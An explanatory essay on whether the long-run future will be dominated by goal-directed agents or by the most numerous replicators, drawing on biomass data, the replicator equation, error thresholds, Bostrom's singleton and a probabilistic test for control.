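# Who dominates the long-run future: agents that pursue aims, or the most numerous replicators

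## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and economists who write about the very distant future disagree about what will shape it. Some expect agents with aims, such as people, governments or intelligent machines, to decide how things turn out. Others expect whatever copies itself most successfully to crowd out everything else, whether or not anyone wants it to. Both sides ask what will "dominate" the long run, but they often mean different things by the word.

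Suppose a world has one owner, who wants to build a ring of telescopes around the sun. She has a recording of a skilled engineer's mind that can run as software, so she makes a trillion copies and puts them to work. The copies are loyal and nearly identical, and they do all the mining, welding and calibrating. Who dominates this world, the owner or the copies?

The engineer dominates by number, since nearly every mind there is a copy of his. Dominance by number means making up the largest share of the population of replicators, a biologist's word for things that exist in copies. The owner dominates by control, which means that her aims explain how things turn out, and other aims would have led to another outcome. The sun has a ring of telescopes because she wanted one, and if she had wanted gardens, the same trillion workers would be planting gardens. Either of them could have the larger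 resource share, which is the fraction of usable matter, energy or wealth that a type holds. The owner might keep all the wealth, or she might pay the workers in energy and land and keep only the right to decide what they build. The copies would then hold the larger resource share, but her aims would still explain the telescopes.

Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* distinguishes three things that can be separate: labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. In his example, a parent hires a security guard, so the guard does the labour, but the parent's values direct it, and those values are about the children. Most workers today labour at least partly for their own aims, and their own welfare ranks high among them. Because the three things usually overlap in this way, it is easy to confuse the two kinds of dominance.

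*Intelligence or Evolution?* contrasts two explanations of the future: "Someone wanted things to turn out that way" and "Selective forces favoured that outcome." Both can be true at once, at different scales, as the post grants, so it narrows the choice to whether someone was trying to produce the outcome or no one was. Markets, biological evolution and arms races fall on the "no one" side. People in a market want particular things, like coffee or light bulbs, but the market's overall shape need not be anything that any of them wanted.

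The spread of farming may be the largest change in human history that nobody aimed for, though everyone involved had aims. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farmers drew more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. This happened even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced.

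The telescope world can be changed to resemble that history. Suppose there is no owner, and the copies of the engineer rent their own computers. Some versions of him work longer hours, earn more and buy more copies of themselves, until those versions fill every machine. There are still a trillion engineers, but nobody planned it. We can't tell the two worlds apart by counting engineers, so we have to ask whether different aims would have led to a different outcome.

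*Intelligence or Evolution?* leaves the question open, but treats it as a practical one because the answer affects what is worth studying. People who expect agents' aims to determine the long-run future have reason to study how agents work and which aims are worth having, while those who expect selection to determine it have more reason to study economics, bargaining and how rivals cooperate.

### Replicators, selection and fitness

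The biologist Richard Dawkins wanted a broader term than "gene", so he defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) recounts. He gave replicators three properties: the type lasts a long time through its copies, it produces many of them, and the copies are accurate. Selection requires only that a replicator's features largely pass to its copies, not that the copies be perfect.

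Genes are the standard example of a replicator, and a computer program also fits the definition. Dawkins argues that a human being does not, because sexual reproduction breaks up and reshuffles a parent's genes in every generation, and a body cannot pass on the changes it undergoes. Neither objection applies to the engineer in the telescope world, because copying him reproduces his whole mind, including whatever he learned yesterday.

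Natural selection is the change in a population that results when inherited differences affect how many copies each type leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed in the 1970s: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Darwin illustrated this with wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, and the pups have long legs too. Over enough generations, long legs spread through the population without any wolf having to want them to.

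Selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal copying. In the telescope world, if the trillion workers are exactly alike, there is no selection among them. They are numerous because the owner ordered them. But if a few copies come out slightly less fond of rest, and whoever finishes the most welds gets the next free computer for a copy, all three conditions are met, and the workforce will start to change in a direction the owner may not have intended.

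Fitness is the expected rate at which a type leaves copies in a given environment. Each part of that definition does some work:

- It says "expected" because luck is not fitness. If two identical workers run on two computers and one computer burns down, the survivor was not the fitter of the two.
- It says "rate" because speed counts as well as number. Two types may leave the same number of offspring each, but if one of them breeds twice as fast, it will spread.
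- It says "in a given environment" because the same trait can help in one place and hurt in another. Loyalty to the owner earns an engineer a trillion copies while she is choosing whom to copy, and might earn him nothing once she is gone.

Biologists have traditionally measured fitness as the expected number of offspring, but this formula has known counterexamples. The philosophers Pence and Ramsey argue that three of the most important ones count against the formula but not against the underlying idea, that fitness is a tendency to leave offspring rather than the number actually left. They propose a new formula for that idea.

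### Agents and singletons

An agent is an entity that represents an outcome and chooses actions because it expects them to bring that outcome about. A wolf chasing a deer is plausibly an agent with respect to catching the deer, but it is not one with respect to the future length of wolves' legs, because it doesn't represent that outcome or act to bring it about.

Agents differ in how far ahead they aim, and most creatures do not aim far. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, observes that animals, including humans, generally pursue nearby goals rather than starting from a distant outcome they want and reasoning backwards to what they should do now. Any large-scale direction in their behaviour comes from many drives and habits acting together. The owner of the telescopes is unusual because she holds one distant outcome in mind and fits everything else to it.

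The same entity can be both an agent and a replicator. Each copy of the engineer, for example, plans his own welds. The dispute is therefore about whether entities' aims or the number of copies they leave will explain the long-run outcome, not about which of two separate groups will win.

The most extreme case on the control side is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

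The term "singleton" is broader than "world government". A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a very powerful machine could be a singleton. Bostrom also allows for a universal moral code that its followers enforce on one another, provided that it is demanding enough to coordinate what a whole world does. A singleton may contain many independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems.

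The owner of the telescopes is a singleton if nobody within reach can threaten her. If a thousand such owners are in contact with one another, none of them is a singleton, even though each has complete control at home. An owner who spends her workers' time on telescopes may then lose ground to a neighbour who spends it on making more workers. A future shaped by aims does not strictly need a singleton, though, and *Intelligence or Evolution?* allows that a few agents could be enough.

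### Minds as software

Several of the main arguments assume that people will one day be able to run a copy of a brain as software. This is usually called mind uploading, and the copy is called an upload. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how it might work. Technicians freeze a brain, cut it into slices and scan each slice at high resolution. Software assembles the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. A powerful enough computer then runs the map, using models of how the basic parts behave.

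The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the system's internal workings. By that report's standard, even a minimal brain emulation must include approximately all of the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, represent the different types of cell and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. Nobody can do this for a human brain yet, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes it as "likely a few decades away."

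Uploading matters here because it would speed up reproduction. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes around fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. An upload can be ready for work as soon as a computer has finished copying it. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads or artificial intelligences could double in days or less. Going from one engineer to a trillion takes forty doublings. At one doubling a day, that is under six weeks, if the owner could build computers that quickly. She surely could not, so the supply of machines and energy would limit her workforce. Human populations have often been limited by how long it takes to bear children and for them to grow up.

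### Why the long run changes the question

Small differences in growth compound, so an advantage too small to matter in a lifetime can eventually decide which type is most numerous, as long as nothing interrupts it. Suppose one type makes up a millionth of a population and grows one percent a year faster than the rest. After eighty years it is still only about two millionths of the population. After roughly 1,400 years it is half, and after another 1,400 all the other types together make up only about a millionth.

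Over such periods, however, interruptions become likely. If a world government had a one in ten thousand chance of forming each year, the chance of one forming within a century would be about one percent, but one would be almost certain to form within a hundred thousand years. The same arithmetic applies to its collapse. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years, break up into competing states, and still have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth stops supporting life.

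The answer therefore depends heavily on whether some arrangement, once in place, could last. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, a state in which some set of values or institutions keeps control for an extremely long time. Bostrom thinks a singleton might achieve it if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent every internal challenge, and he thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. If he is right on both counts, selection may operate for only a limited period. But if singletons form and dissolve like other governments, selection can resume each time one falls.

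The present is not a very good guide to the long-run outcome. Countries today survive despite many practices that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi suggests that rapid technological change may be part of the reason. An institution well suited to one level of technology has little time to spread before the technology changes and something else works better. If invention eventually slows, selection would have much longer to act on the institutions that remain.

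### The debate since 1998

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) modelled a wave of interstellar settlement in which selection determines how the settlers at the frontier behave. Bostrom asked in 2004 whether unguided competition might eliminate the things people value even while civilization kept growing more complex. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that settlers who want happy lives could spread through space almost as fast as settlers who want only to spread, and Christiano made a related case the following year for long-range aims in general. Assadi later used the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and set out the conditions that might prevent it. In 2025 Carlsmith examined cases in which good values might be at a disadvantage because of their content.

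## Dominance as being the most numerous

A short formula makes dominance by number exact. If n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on are the numbers of each type, the share of type i is

xᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …)

and the dominant type is the one with the largest xᵢ. It need not have a majority. With a hundred types in the running, one of them could lead with two percent.

Before counting, someone has to decide what to count and which things belong to the same type. These decisions are harder than the counting, and they often determine which type is the most numerous.

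### What to count

There are nearly 20 million billion ants, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*, or about two and a half million for every human. But together they contain only about 12 million tonnes of carbon, and humans contain about five times as much. One could also count colonies instead of individual ants. Most ants are workers that rarely or never breed, and it takes a colony to produce new colonies, so a biologist has good reason to treat the colony as the thing that reproduces.

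Larger units of this kind have formed repeatedly. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, describes single cells joining into bodies, insects into colonies and people into states. Each step adds a new kind of unit to count. A person can be counted as one organism or as about thirty trillion cells. *Community, Distribution, and Ecological Roles of Estuarine Archaea* puts the world's bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life) at more than 1.2 × 10³⁰ cells. That is about 150 billion billion for each human being, but only about five million for each human cell.

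In a count of genes, the competitors are different versions of the same gene, not different species. Every living cell, bacterial or human, carries some version of the genes for making proteins, so counting those genes would not compare bacteria with humans.

Ideas can be replicators too. According to Tomasik, they compete for human attention, and the ones that suit human brains spread. An idea can spread even if the people who hold it leave few or no descendants. The Shakers, a Christian sect, forbade procreation, so they had to recruit members from outside.

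Which organism dominates depends as much on how organisms are grouped as on the unit of measurement. "Bacteria" covers a vast number of species, while "humans" covers one. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), livestock and pets make up 59% of the total weight of mammals, humans 36%, and wild mammals 5%. If mammals are grouped by species instead, cattle dominate with 38%, slightly more than humans.

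### Life on Earth by weight

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every major group of living things. It measures mass in carbon, so that water does not inflate the figures for organisms such as jellyfish. Together, the groups contain about 550 gigatonnes of carbon.

| Group | Carbon (gigatonnes) | Share of all life |
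|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | about 80% |
| Bacteria | 70 | about 13% |
| Fungi | 12 | 2% |
| Archaea | 7 | 1% |
| Protists (mostly single-celled) | 4 | 0.7% |
| Animals | 2 | 0.4% |
| – livestock | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| – humans | 0.06 | 0.01% |
| – wild mammals | 0.007 | 0.001% |
| – poultry | 0.005 | 0.001% |
| – wild birds | 0.002 | 0.0004% |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 0.04% |

By weight, then, most life on Earth is plants. The estimate for plants is uncertain by a factor of about 1.2, but the one for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, mainly because so many of them live deep underground, where few people have looked. Even so, Bar-On and colleagues put the probability that plants outweigh bacteria at about 90%. Another estimate from 2018, reported in the Encyclopedia of the Environment, would widen the gap, since it puts bacteria and archaea together at 23 to 31 gigatonnes, compared with nearly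 80 in the census.

Plants outweigh bacteria even if we leave out the biomass that does very little. About 70% of plant biomass is woody stems and trunks, and about 90% of bacterial biomass lies deep underground. Without these, about 150 gigatonnes of roots and leaves remain, against about 9 gigatonnes of bacteria.

Ranking animals by number gives quite different leaders than ranking them by weight. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, outnumber every other kind of animal but make up about 1% of animal weight. Neither measure is right in general. Weight is closer to resource share, since a large animal uses more food and land than a small one, while number is closer to what natural selection acts on, since selection favors whatever leaves more copies.

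A large population doesn't have to copy itself quickly, either. Bacteria deep underground take from several months to thousands of years to replace themselves, yet they are among the most abundant living things. The drifting, plant-like cells of the open ocean multiply quickly but contain only about 0.3 gigatonnes of carbon at any moment, because other creatures eat them almost as fast as they multiply. These cells produce much of the ocean's new living matter, which totals about 49 gigatonnes a year, nearly as much as the land's 56.

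### Gould's age of bacteria

The best-known argument for dominance by number comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Planet of the Bacteria* (1996), he argued that it has always been the age of bacteria, which he called dominant "on any possible, reasonable or fair criterion". As a child he had learned instead to divide the history of life into an age of fishes, an age of reptiles and so on up to an "Age of Man".

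He judged dominance by several criteria. Bacteria appear in the fossil record at least 3.5 billion years ago, and animals only about 580 million years ago, when five-sixths of life's history had already passed. Bacteria would survive a nuclear war that killed humans and most other large land animals. Bacteria also account for most of life's variety. Genetic sequencing divided life into three domains, and two of them consist entirely of bacteria in the everyday sense, which includes archaea. Plants, animals and fungi are three small branches of the third domain.

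Gould noted that one person's gut holds, over a lifetime, far more *E. coli*, a single species of bacteria, than there have ever been human beings. Bacteria live everywhere that anything lives, including rock thousands of feet down, where some live without sunlight on energy from chemical reactions between the rock and water.

Gould recognized that the history of bacteria didn't prove his case, because they might have dominated early life and then declined while later forms flourished. So he also argued that the rest of life still depends on them. Bacteria first put oxygen into the atmosphere, they convert nitrogen into a form that plants can use, and they and fungi break down dead organisms. He thought the biosphere could manage very well without animals but not without this recycling.

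He was more careful about his last criterion, weight. Based on new discoveries of life underground, he called it plausible but unproven that bacteria outweigh the world's forests. Better sampling has since cut estimates of the microbes beneath the seabed by a factor of about a hundred, and the later census puts plants well ahead of bacteria. So bacteria fail at least one reasonable criterion for dominance.

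The other claims about bacteria still hold, but they measure different things. Age and toughness concern how long bacteria last, and nitrogen recycling concerns what other organisms need. Only the cell count measures dominance by number in the strict sense, and bacteria easily rank first. Philosophers of biology have adopted the slogan, and O'Malley and Dupre extend it to the future in *Size doesn't matter*, writing that natural history always will be the age of bacteria.

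That prediction needs more than a census. It needs some account of how shares change.

### How a share grows

Biologists describe the change with the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − φ)

Its symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is the share of type i, as before.
- dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes over time.
- fᵢ is the fitness of type i, here its growth rate. It may depend on how common each type is.
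- φ (the Greek letter phi) is the average fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share: φ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …

A type gains share when its fitness is above average and loses share when it is below, so a type can grow and still lose share if it doubles its numbers while all the others triple theirs. As fitter types spread, they raise the average, and a trait that once gave its bearers an advantage becomes normal. Because xᵢ multiplies everything else in the equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, which means the equation cannot introduce new types.

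Suppose a new type makes up 1% of a population and grows at 2.1% a year, compounding continuously, while the rest grow at 2.0%. With only two types, the ratio of new to old depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is 0.001 a year:

x / (1 − x) = (1/99) × e^(0.001t)

Here x is the new type's share, t is the time in years, and e is the constant 2.718…. The new type reaches half when the ratio equals 1, so e^(0.001t) must equal 99, which takes about 4,600 years. Its share grows slowly at first, reaching 2.7% after a thousand years and about 9% after 2,300, but it goes from half to 99% in the next 4,600 years.

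The population could not keep growing at these rates for 4,600 years, because it would multiply by about 10⁴⁰. If it started as a hundred bacteria, one of them with the advantage, its mass would grow from about a ten-billionth of a gram to more than two hundred times that of the Earth.

The population runs out of food or room long before the newcomer wins. It grows a thousandfold in only about 350 years, and in that time the newcomer's share rises from 1% to 1.4%. Nearly all of the competition therefore happens after the population has stopped growing, when one type can gain members only if another loses them. Tomasik describes the same order of events, in which processes that copy themselves fill the space they have, and once space or energy is short, those better at taking what they need become more common.

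The equation still holds in a full world, since it depends only on the gap between fᵢ and φ. If the gap stays at 0.1 percentage points, the newcomer still needs about 4,600 years. But the gap may shrink or reverse once the population stops expanding. The newcomer's advantage was in growing quickly when there was room, and in a crowded world, types that can keep the space they have or live on very little, as the bacteria deep underground do, may do better.

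Since the 1850s, humans and their domesticated mammals have both grown in total mass and displaced wild mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues found in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Today humans and domesticated mammals weigh about 1,100 million tonnes and wild mammals about 60 million. Wild mammals lost some 140 million tonnes while the others gained about 900 million, so most of the gain was new growth rather than displacement. Our World in Data attributes this growth to fossil fuels, fertiliser, better crops and cleared land, which allowed the world to support more people and livestock.

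### What selection needs

All selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal copying. The worked example also requires the difference between the types to last. If the old type acquires the new type's advantage, as bacteria do by exchanging genes and firms do by copying each other's methods, both grow at 2.1% and their shares stop changing.

The environment must stay stable enough for the same trait to remain an advantage. Suppose the climate swings back and forth, so that the newcomer's trait alternates every five hundred years between an advantage and an equal handicap. The newcomer's share then keeps rising from 1% to about 1.6% and falling back to 1%.

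A small advantage also needs enough generations to take effect. Cutting the advantage to a tenth makes the wait ten times as long, so with a gap of 0.01 percentage points the newcomer would need about 46,000 generations to reach half the population. Bacteria that divide every hour would take a little over five years to go through that many generations, while elephants would take about a million years.

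Luck also matters, though the replicator equation leaves it out. In a finite population, a rare type can die out by accident however fit it is, and selection reliably favours a fitter type only once it has enough members. Until then, its fate depends mostly on chance. If a generation lasts a year and the population stays the same size, a single individual with the newcomer's advantage has only one or two chances in a thousand of founding a line that takes over. If ten thousand individuals in a population of a million have that advantage, their type is almost certain to take over.

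### When copying errors destroy an advantage

Inheritance can be imperfect, but only up to a limit. The biochemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have stored information. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) defines this "error threshold" as a mutation rate above which harmful mutations are so frequent that a population loses its favoured type.

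Suppose a molecule with a thousand chemical "letters" copies itself twice as fast as any altered version. The original can persist only if more than half its copies are perfect, since otherwise its speed does not make up for the spoiled copies. If one letter in 2,000 is miscopied, about 61% of the copies are perfect. Twice 0.61 is 1.22, which is more than 1, so the original survives. If one letter in 1,000 is miscopied, only about 37% are perfect. Twice 0.37 is 0.74, so the original disappears, even though it copies faster than any altered version.

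Even in the first case, the exact sequence settles at only about 21% of the population, alongside many slightly miscopied versions of itself. Again, whether it dominates depends on how we group the sequences, since it and its near relatives together may make up nearly the whole population.

A type with a small growth advantage must copy itself much more accurately to keep that advantage than a type with a large one. In the worked example, the newcomer grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest. If copying errors turn more than about one in a thousand of its members into the ordinary type each year, it loses more members to those errors than its faster growth adds. Anyone who expects tiny differences in growth to decide the far future is therefore assuming that the types will copy themselves very accurately for a very long time. Digital copies with error correction might be accurate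 enough, and they are discussed further under whether agents could control selection.

The error threshold concerns which type leads. Bull and colleagues distinguish it from an extinction threshold, at which harmful mutations kill the whole population. Past the error threshold, there may be as many molecules as ever, but the sequence that selection favoured is gone. *Viral quasispecies* describes the result as drift, in which the population wanders through possible sequences.

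*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains that the threshold would exist even in an infinite population, where accidents average out, so luck isn't the cause. But the same paper warns against treating the threshold as a law for all replicators. Most studies assume, as the example above does, that one sequence is best and all others copy at the same lower rate. With other assumptions, the threshold can move or disappear. Bull and colleagues also show that there can be several thresholds, so a population might lose its best type but keep the second best.

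### When being common is a handicap

The worked example gives each type a fixed growth rate, but fitness often depends on how common a type already is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. For example, a parasite that can attack the most common host has more victims available, so that host suffers most. Tomasik points out that eating other organisms is a good way to live, but not every organism can be a predator, because there would be no prey.

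Suppose the newcomer has an advantage of 0.1 percentage points while it is very rare, and this advantage shrinks steadily as it spreads, becoming an equal disadvantage by the time it is universal. The advantage reaches zero when the newcomer makes up half the population, so its share stops growing there. If an accident or a plague moves its share to 60% or 40%, selection brings it back to 50%. Selection therefore maintains a permanent mixture. If the advantage had reached zero at 10%, the newcomer's share would have stopped growing at 10%.

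With three types, the population may never settle. Suppose A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each type in turn becomes common, which helps the type that displaces it to grow, so no single type dominates in the long run.

This is one reason why billions of years of competition have not left the sea with a single best species of plankton, even though plankton all live on much the same light and water. Another is that energy used for defence is not available for growth, so no organism can be best at everything. Gould's age of bacteria fits this pattern, because bacteria dominate as a group but no one kind has pushed out the rest.

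Sometimes being common helps a type spread instead. People learn the language that most of their neighbours speak, and buy the machine that most shops can repair. Such a type has to pass a tipping point before it spreads, and may then take over completely. The winner can be whichever type got ahead early, even if a better one arrives later. So selection can produce a single winner, but it can also produce a lasting mix of types, or a winner that won because of its early lead.

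### Chickens, wheat and a harmless virus

The chicken is the most numerous bird species by a wide margin. According to Our World in Data, poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes in total and make up about 71% of all bird weight, though the share is uncertain because two methods of estimating the weight of wild birds gave 5 million and 24 million tonnes. At one or two kilograms a bird, that is 15 to 30 billion poultry. Wild birds probably outnumber them, with estimates of 50 billion and 300 billion, but those are spread over nearly ten thousand species.

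Almost all of those chickens exist because people eat chicken and eggs. If everyone lost interest in eating both, farmers would stop hatching chicks and nearly the whole population would be gone within a few years. The chicken is fit in the sense defined earlier, since it leaves a great many copies in its environment, but that environment is mostly farms, where farmers decide which chickens breed. Dominance by number correctly identifies the most common bird but leaves out the people its numbers depend on. Whether humans control the species is a question about the other kind of dominance.

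Wheat is a less clear case than chickens. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all the world's crops contain about 10 gigatonnes of carbon, some 2% of plant biomass. That understates how much people grow, because they harvest a field and sow it again while a forest stands for centuries. Like chickens, wheat depends on people, who clear the land and sow the seed. But people depend on wheat too. They could give up chicken in a year, whereas giving up grain would starve a large part of the world. Wheat spread across the plains of several continents because farmers each chose to sow it for the next year's food, but nobody planned the overall spread.

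A virus could infect every human being, with billions of copies in each body, and cause no symptoms. A virus this numerous is easy to imagine, since all viruses together may weigh about three times as much as humanity, though that estimate could be wrong by a factor of twenty. It would outnumber people by billions to one, yet only virologists would notice if it vanished. It could not copy itself without human cells, and its numbers would rise and fall with ours. If people settled another planet, the virus would spread there too, but only because people carried it.

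Some bacteria need hosts, but most would survive without humans, who could not survive without bacteria. Harvard Magazine's *Bacteria Are the Cake* points out that humans evolved to fit into a bacterial world, rather than the reverse. Bacteria and the harmless virus both far outnumber humans, so a count of copies does not distinguish bacteria, which human life depends on, from a virus whose loss would change nothing.

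## Dominance as getting what one aims at

In dominance by control, an entity controls an outcome if a different aim would have led to a correspondingly different outcome. The number of chickens depends in this way on what people want, but not on what chickens want. If chickens came to prefer worms to grain, farmers would still hatch as many as they could sell.

### A test for control

The word "accordingly" matters because almost any change in the past alters the present. If Julius Caesar had wanted to be a poet, different people would have met and had children, and after two thousand years almost nobody alive today would have been born. But Caesar did not control who is alive today, because he had no way of aiming at one set of people instead of another.

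One way to put a number on control is to compare two probabilities:

control over X = P(X, if the entity aims at X) − P(X, if it aims at something else)

Suppose the owner in the telescope world has a 95% chance of getting her ring of telescopes if she wants it, and the ring has a 1% chance of appearing if she wants gardens instead. Her control over the telescopes is the difference, 0.94. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow has zero control over it, because it would rise whatever she wanted. An entity that dominates by control has high control across a wide range of aims, as the owner would if she could have got gardens just as reliably.

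The simplest version of this test is unclear about the owner's loyal workers, because it doesn't specify whether she could have responded to a change in their aims. If all trillion copies of the engineer had wanted gardens, they would have made gardens if she couldn't stop them. But if she was still choosing whom to copy, she would have picked a different engineer and got her telescopes. So the test should change one entity's aims at the start and then let everyone else react. On that version the owner passes and the engineer fails, because she can replace him and he can't replace her. If she had already given the workers control of every machine, they would pass too, and she would at best share control with them.

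Competition can make owners replaceable as well. A baker who sells bread for less than the flour costs will go bankrupt, and another baker will take over the shop. A baker controls whether her shop sells rye bread tomorrow, but not what bread costs in her town in ten years. Anyone who claims that an agent has control therefore has to specify the outcome and the date.

Control also differs from number in that there may be nobody who has it. Every population has a most numerous type, barring ties, but a world may turn out in a way that nobody's aims explain.

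### Real aims and apparent ones

The test makes sense only for things that have aims, and behaviour can be a poor guide to which things do. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, seem to plan their routes. They appear to study the ground before taking long detours to their prey, and they keep going after it is out of sight. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reports that experiments found the spiders follow a simple rule, choosing their direction at each moment by whether they see horizontal lines.

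Experimenters can look for real aims by changing what an animal wants. In a test that Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, and experimenters then condition it to stop valuing the food. If the rat keeps pressing, it was acting from habit. Dickinson requires that the rat stop pressing, and also that it be able to learn that the food has come to depend on a different action. He argues that rats meet both requirements. Okasha considers the second too strict, since an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which action causes which reward.

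Dickinson's first requirement is close to the test for control, but it concerns what the rat does, while control concerns what happens as a result. A rat might stop pressing a disconnected lever once it stopped wanting food, which would show that it had an aim even though it never controlled the food.

A behaviour can have a clear beneficiary without anyone aiming at the result. Ants infected with a certain liver fluke climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp themselves to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat them. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The climb harms the ant, and we have no reason to think the fluke pictures a sheep. Selection fully explains the behaviour, because flukes that had this effect on ants left more offspring.

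Biologists often describe such cases as if somebody wanted the result, saying for instance that worker honeybees eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's offspring raised instead. Okasha accepts this as a useful shorthand for what a behaviour evolved to do, provided that the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits all serve one overall goal. The infected ant lacks this unity, since its foraging keeps it alive and its climbing gets it eaten.

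### Genes as little agents

The same shorthand, applied to genes, can make them seem to control the world already. People say that genes build bodies in order to spread themselves, as if genes had a goal and had achieved it. In a 2009 book quoted in *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warned that once we start to think of "little agents with agendas", even as a metaphor, it can be hard to stop.

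In a published exchange about the book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that Godfrey-Smith had not shown that anyone was being misled. Dennett thinks there is no sharp line between having aims and behaving as if one had them, and that talk of strategies and beneficiaries helps biologists reason well. Godfrey-Smith replied that he did not dispute selection or adaptation, and opposed only the idea that evolution itself is a contest between agents.

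His reply included an example in which looking for a scheming gene gives the wrong answer. Suppose some organisms carry gene A and others carry gene B. Each gene makes its carrier produce a useful chemical that its neighbours share, but producing it reduces the carrier's own fitness. No organism carries both genes, because the combination is lethal, and a third kind carries neither and produces nothing. If A-carriers live next to B-carriers, and the third kind live among themselves, then both A and B spread, although A-carriers never help other A-carriers. Someone who believed that help can evolve only if it benefits copies of the gene that causes it would wrongly expect the helpers to die out.

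Veit gives a laboratory example in which some mutant bacteria make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of a beaker, where there is oxygen. Other cells then stop making glue but still get the oxygen. Biologists called these cells cheats, because they multiply until the mat falls apart. But in a 2014 experiment, groups of bacteria whose life cycle included the cheats did better than groups that had to get rid of them. The loose cells could leave a failing mat and start a new one. Veit suspects that the word "cheat" kept people from thinking of this sooner. That is hard to prove, and he grants that the mistake may have been giving these cells the wrong role, rather than giving cells roles at all.

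The question of control doesn't depend on how useful the metaphor is to biologists. A gene does not represent any outcome, so it has no aim to change when we apply the test. Swapping it for another gene would change only what the gene does. Natural selection as a whole has no aim to change either. If we allowed that Mother Nature wants fit organisms, every result of selection would count as something an agent was trying to produce, and the dispute about what shapes the future would disappear by definition. According to Veit, Okasha also rejects this picture of selection, but because it encourages the false belief that evolution always leads to higher fitness.

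Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line between things that have aims and things that don't, and many creatures are borderline cases. But as Okasha points out, a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear cases on both sides. For example, the telescope owner has aims, while a gene does not.

Groups can have aims too. Economists routinely treat households, firms and nations as agents, and Veit thinks this works if conflict between the parts is limited, the same condition that applies to organisms. A well-run firm usually meets this condition, but humanity as a whole so far has not.

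### Was anyone trying?

Applying the test to the whole future again raises the question in *Intelligence or Evolution?* of whether anyone was trying to produce the outcome.

The post gives two arguments for expecting that someone will have dominated the future, in the sense of getting what they aimed at. The first is that what people want has repeatedly come about, seemingly because they plan and reason. The second is that an ideal agent would have accurate beliefs and take whatever actions it expected to achieve its desires, so the more capable an agent became, the better its desires would predict what happened. The post concedes that both arguments leave out rivals, since two very capable agents who want opposite things can't both get their way.

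The record also supports the other side. Selection explains much about which creatures and ideas are common today, and the world looks more like a competitive market than like the work of one decision-maker. To show that this will last, one would have to argue that no single agent will race ahead of all the others, and explain why cooperation should stop growing after cells have joined into bodies and people into tribes, firms and civilizations. The post leaves both points open.

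One reader suggested that both explanations might be true. The author thought this would in fact favor the evolutionary explanation, since it would mean that no intelligence ever permanently escapes selection. Another reader doubted the record of plans that worked, because people are good at finding reasons afterwards for what they did, and because we hear about the plans that succeed.

A harder objection came up in the same discussion. When some people want X, others want to prevent it, and X happens, we can say either that X happened because the first group wanted it or that an impersonal process determined which side won. For example, X may have been an idea that spread easily, so more people ended up supporting it. Most political history looks like this, so if we can't separate the two explanations here, we can't separate them in many of the cases that matter.

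The author replied that the story leaves out how the first group won. If its members anticipated and outmanoeuvred their opponents, and consistently do so for whatever they want, then it looks much more like intelligence. A long run of victories is not enough to show that they would get whatever they wanted. Suppose two parties in a town fight over a hundred proposals, and the Blues win 95 of them. If the cheaper option nearly always wins and the Blues nearly always back it, their aims may have made no difference. To find out, we would have to see what happens when they back the expensive option. If they still win 95% of the time, and an option they oppose wins only 5% of the time, their control is 0.9. Their control is zero if the cheaper option wins 95% of the time whoever backs it.

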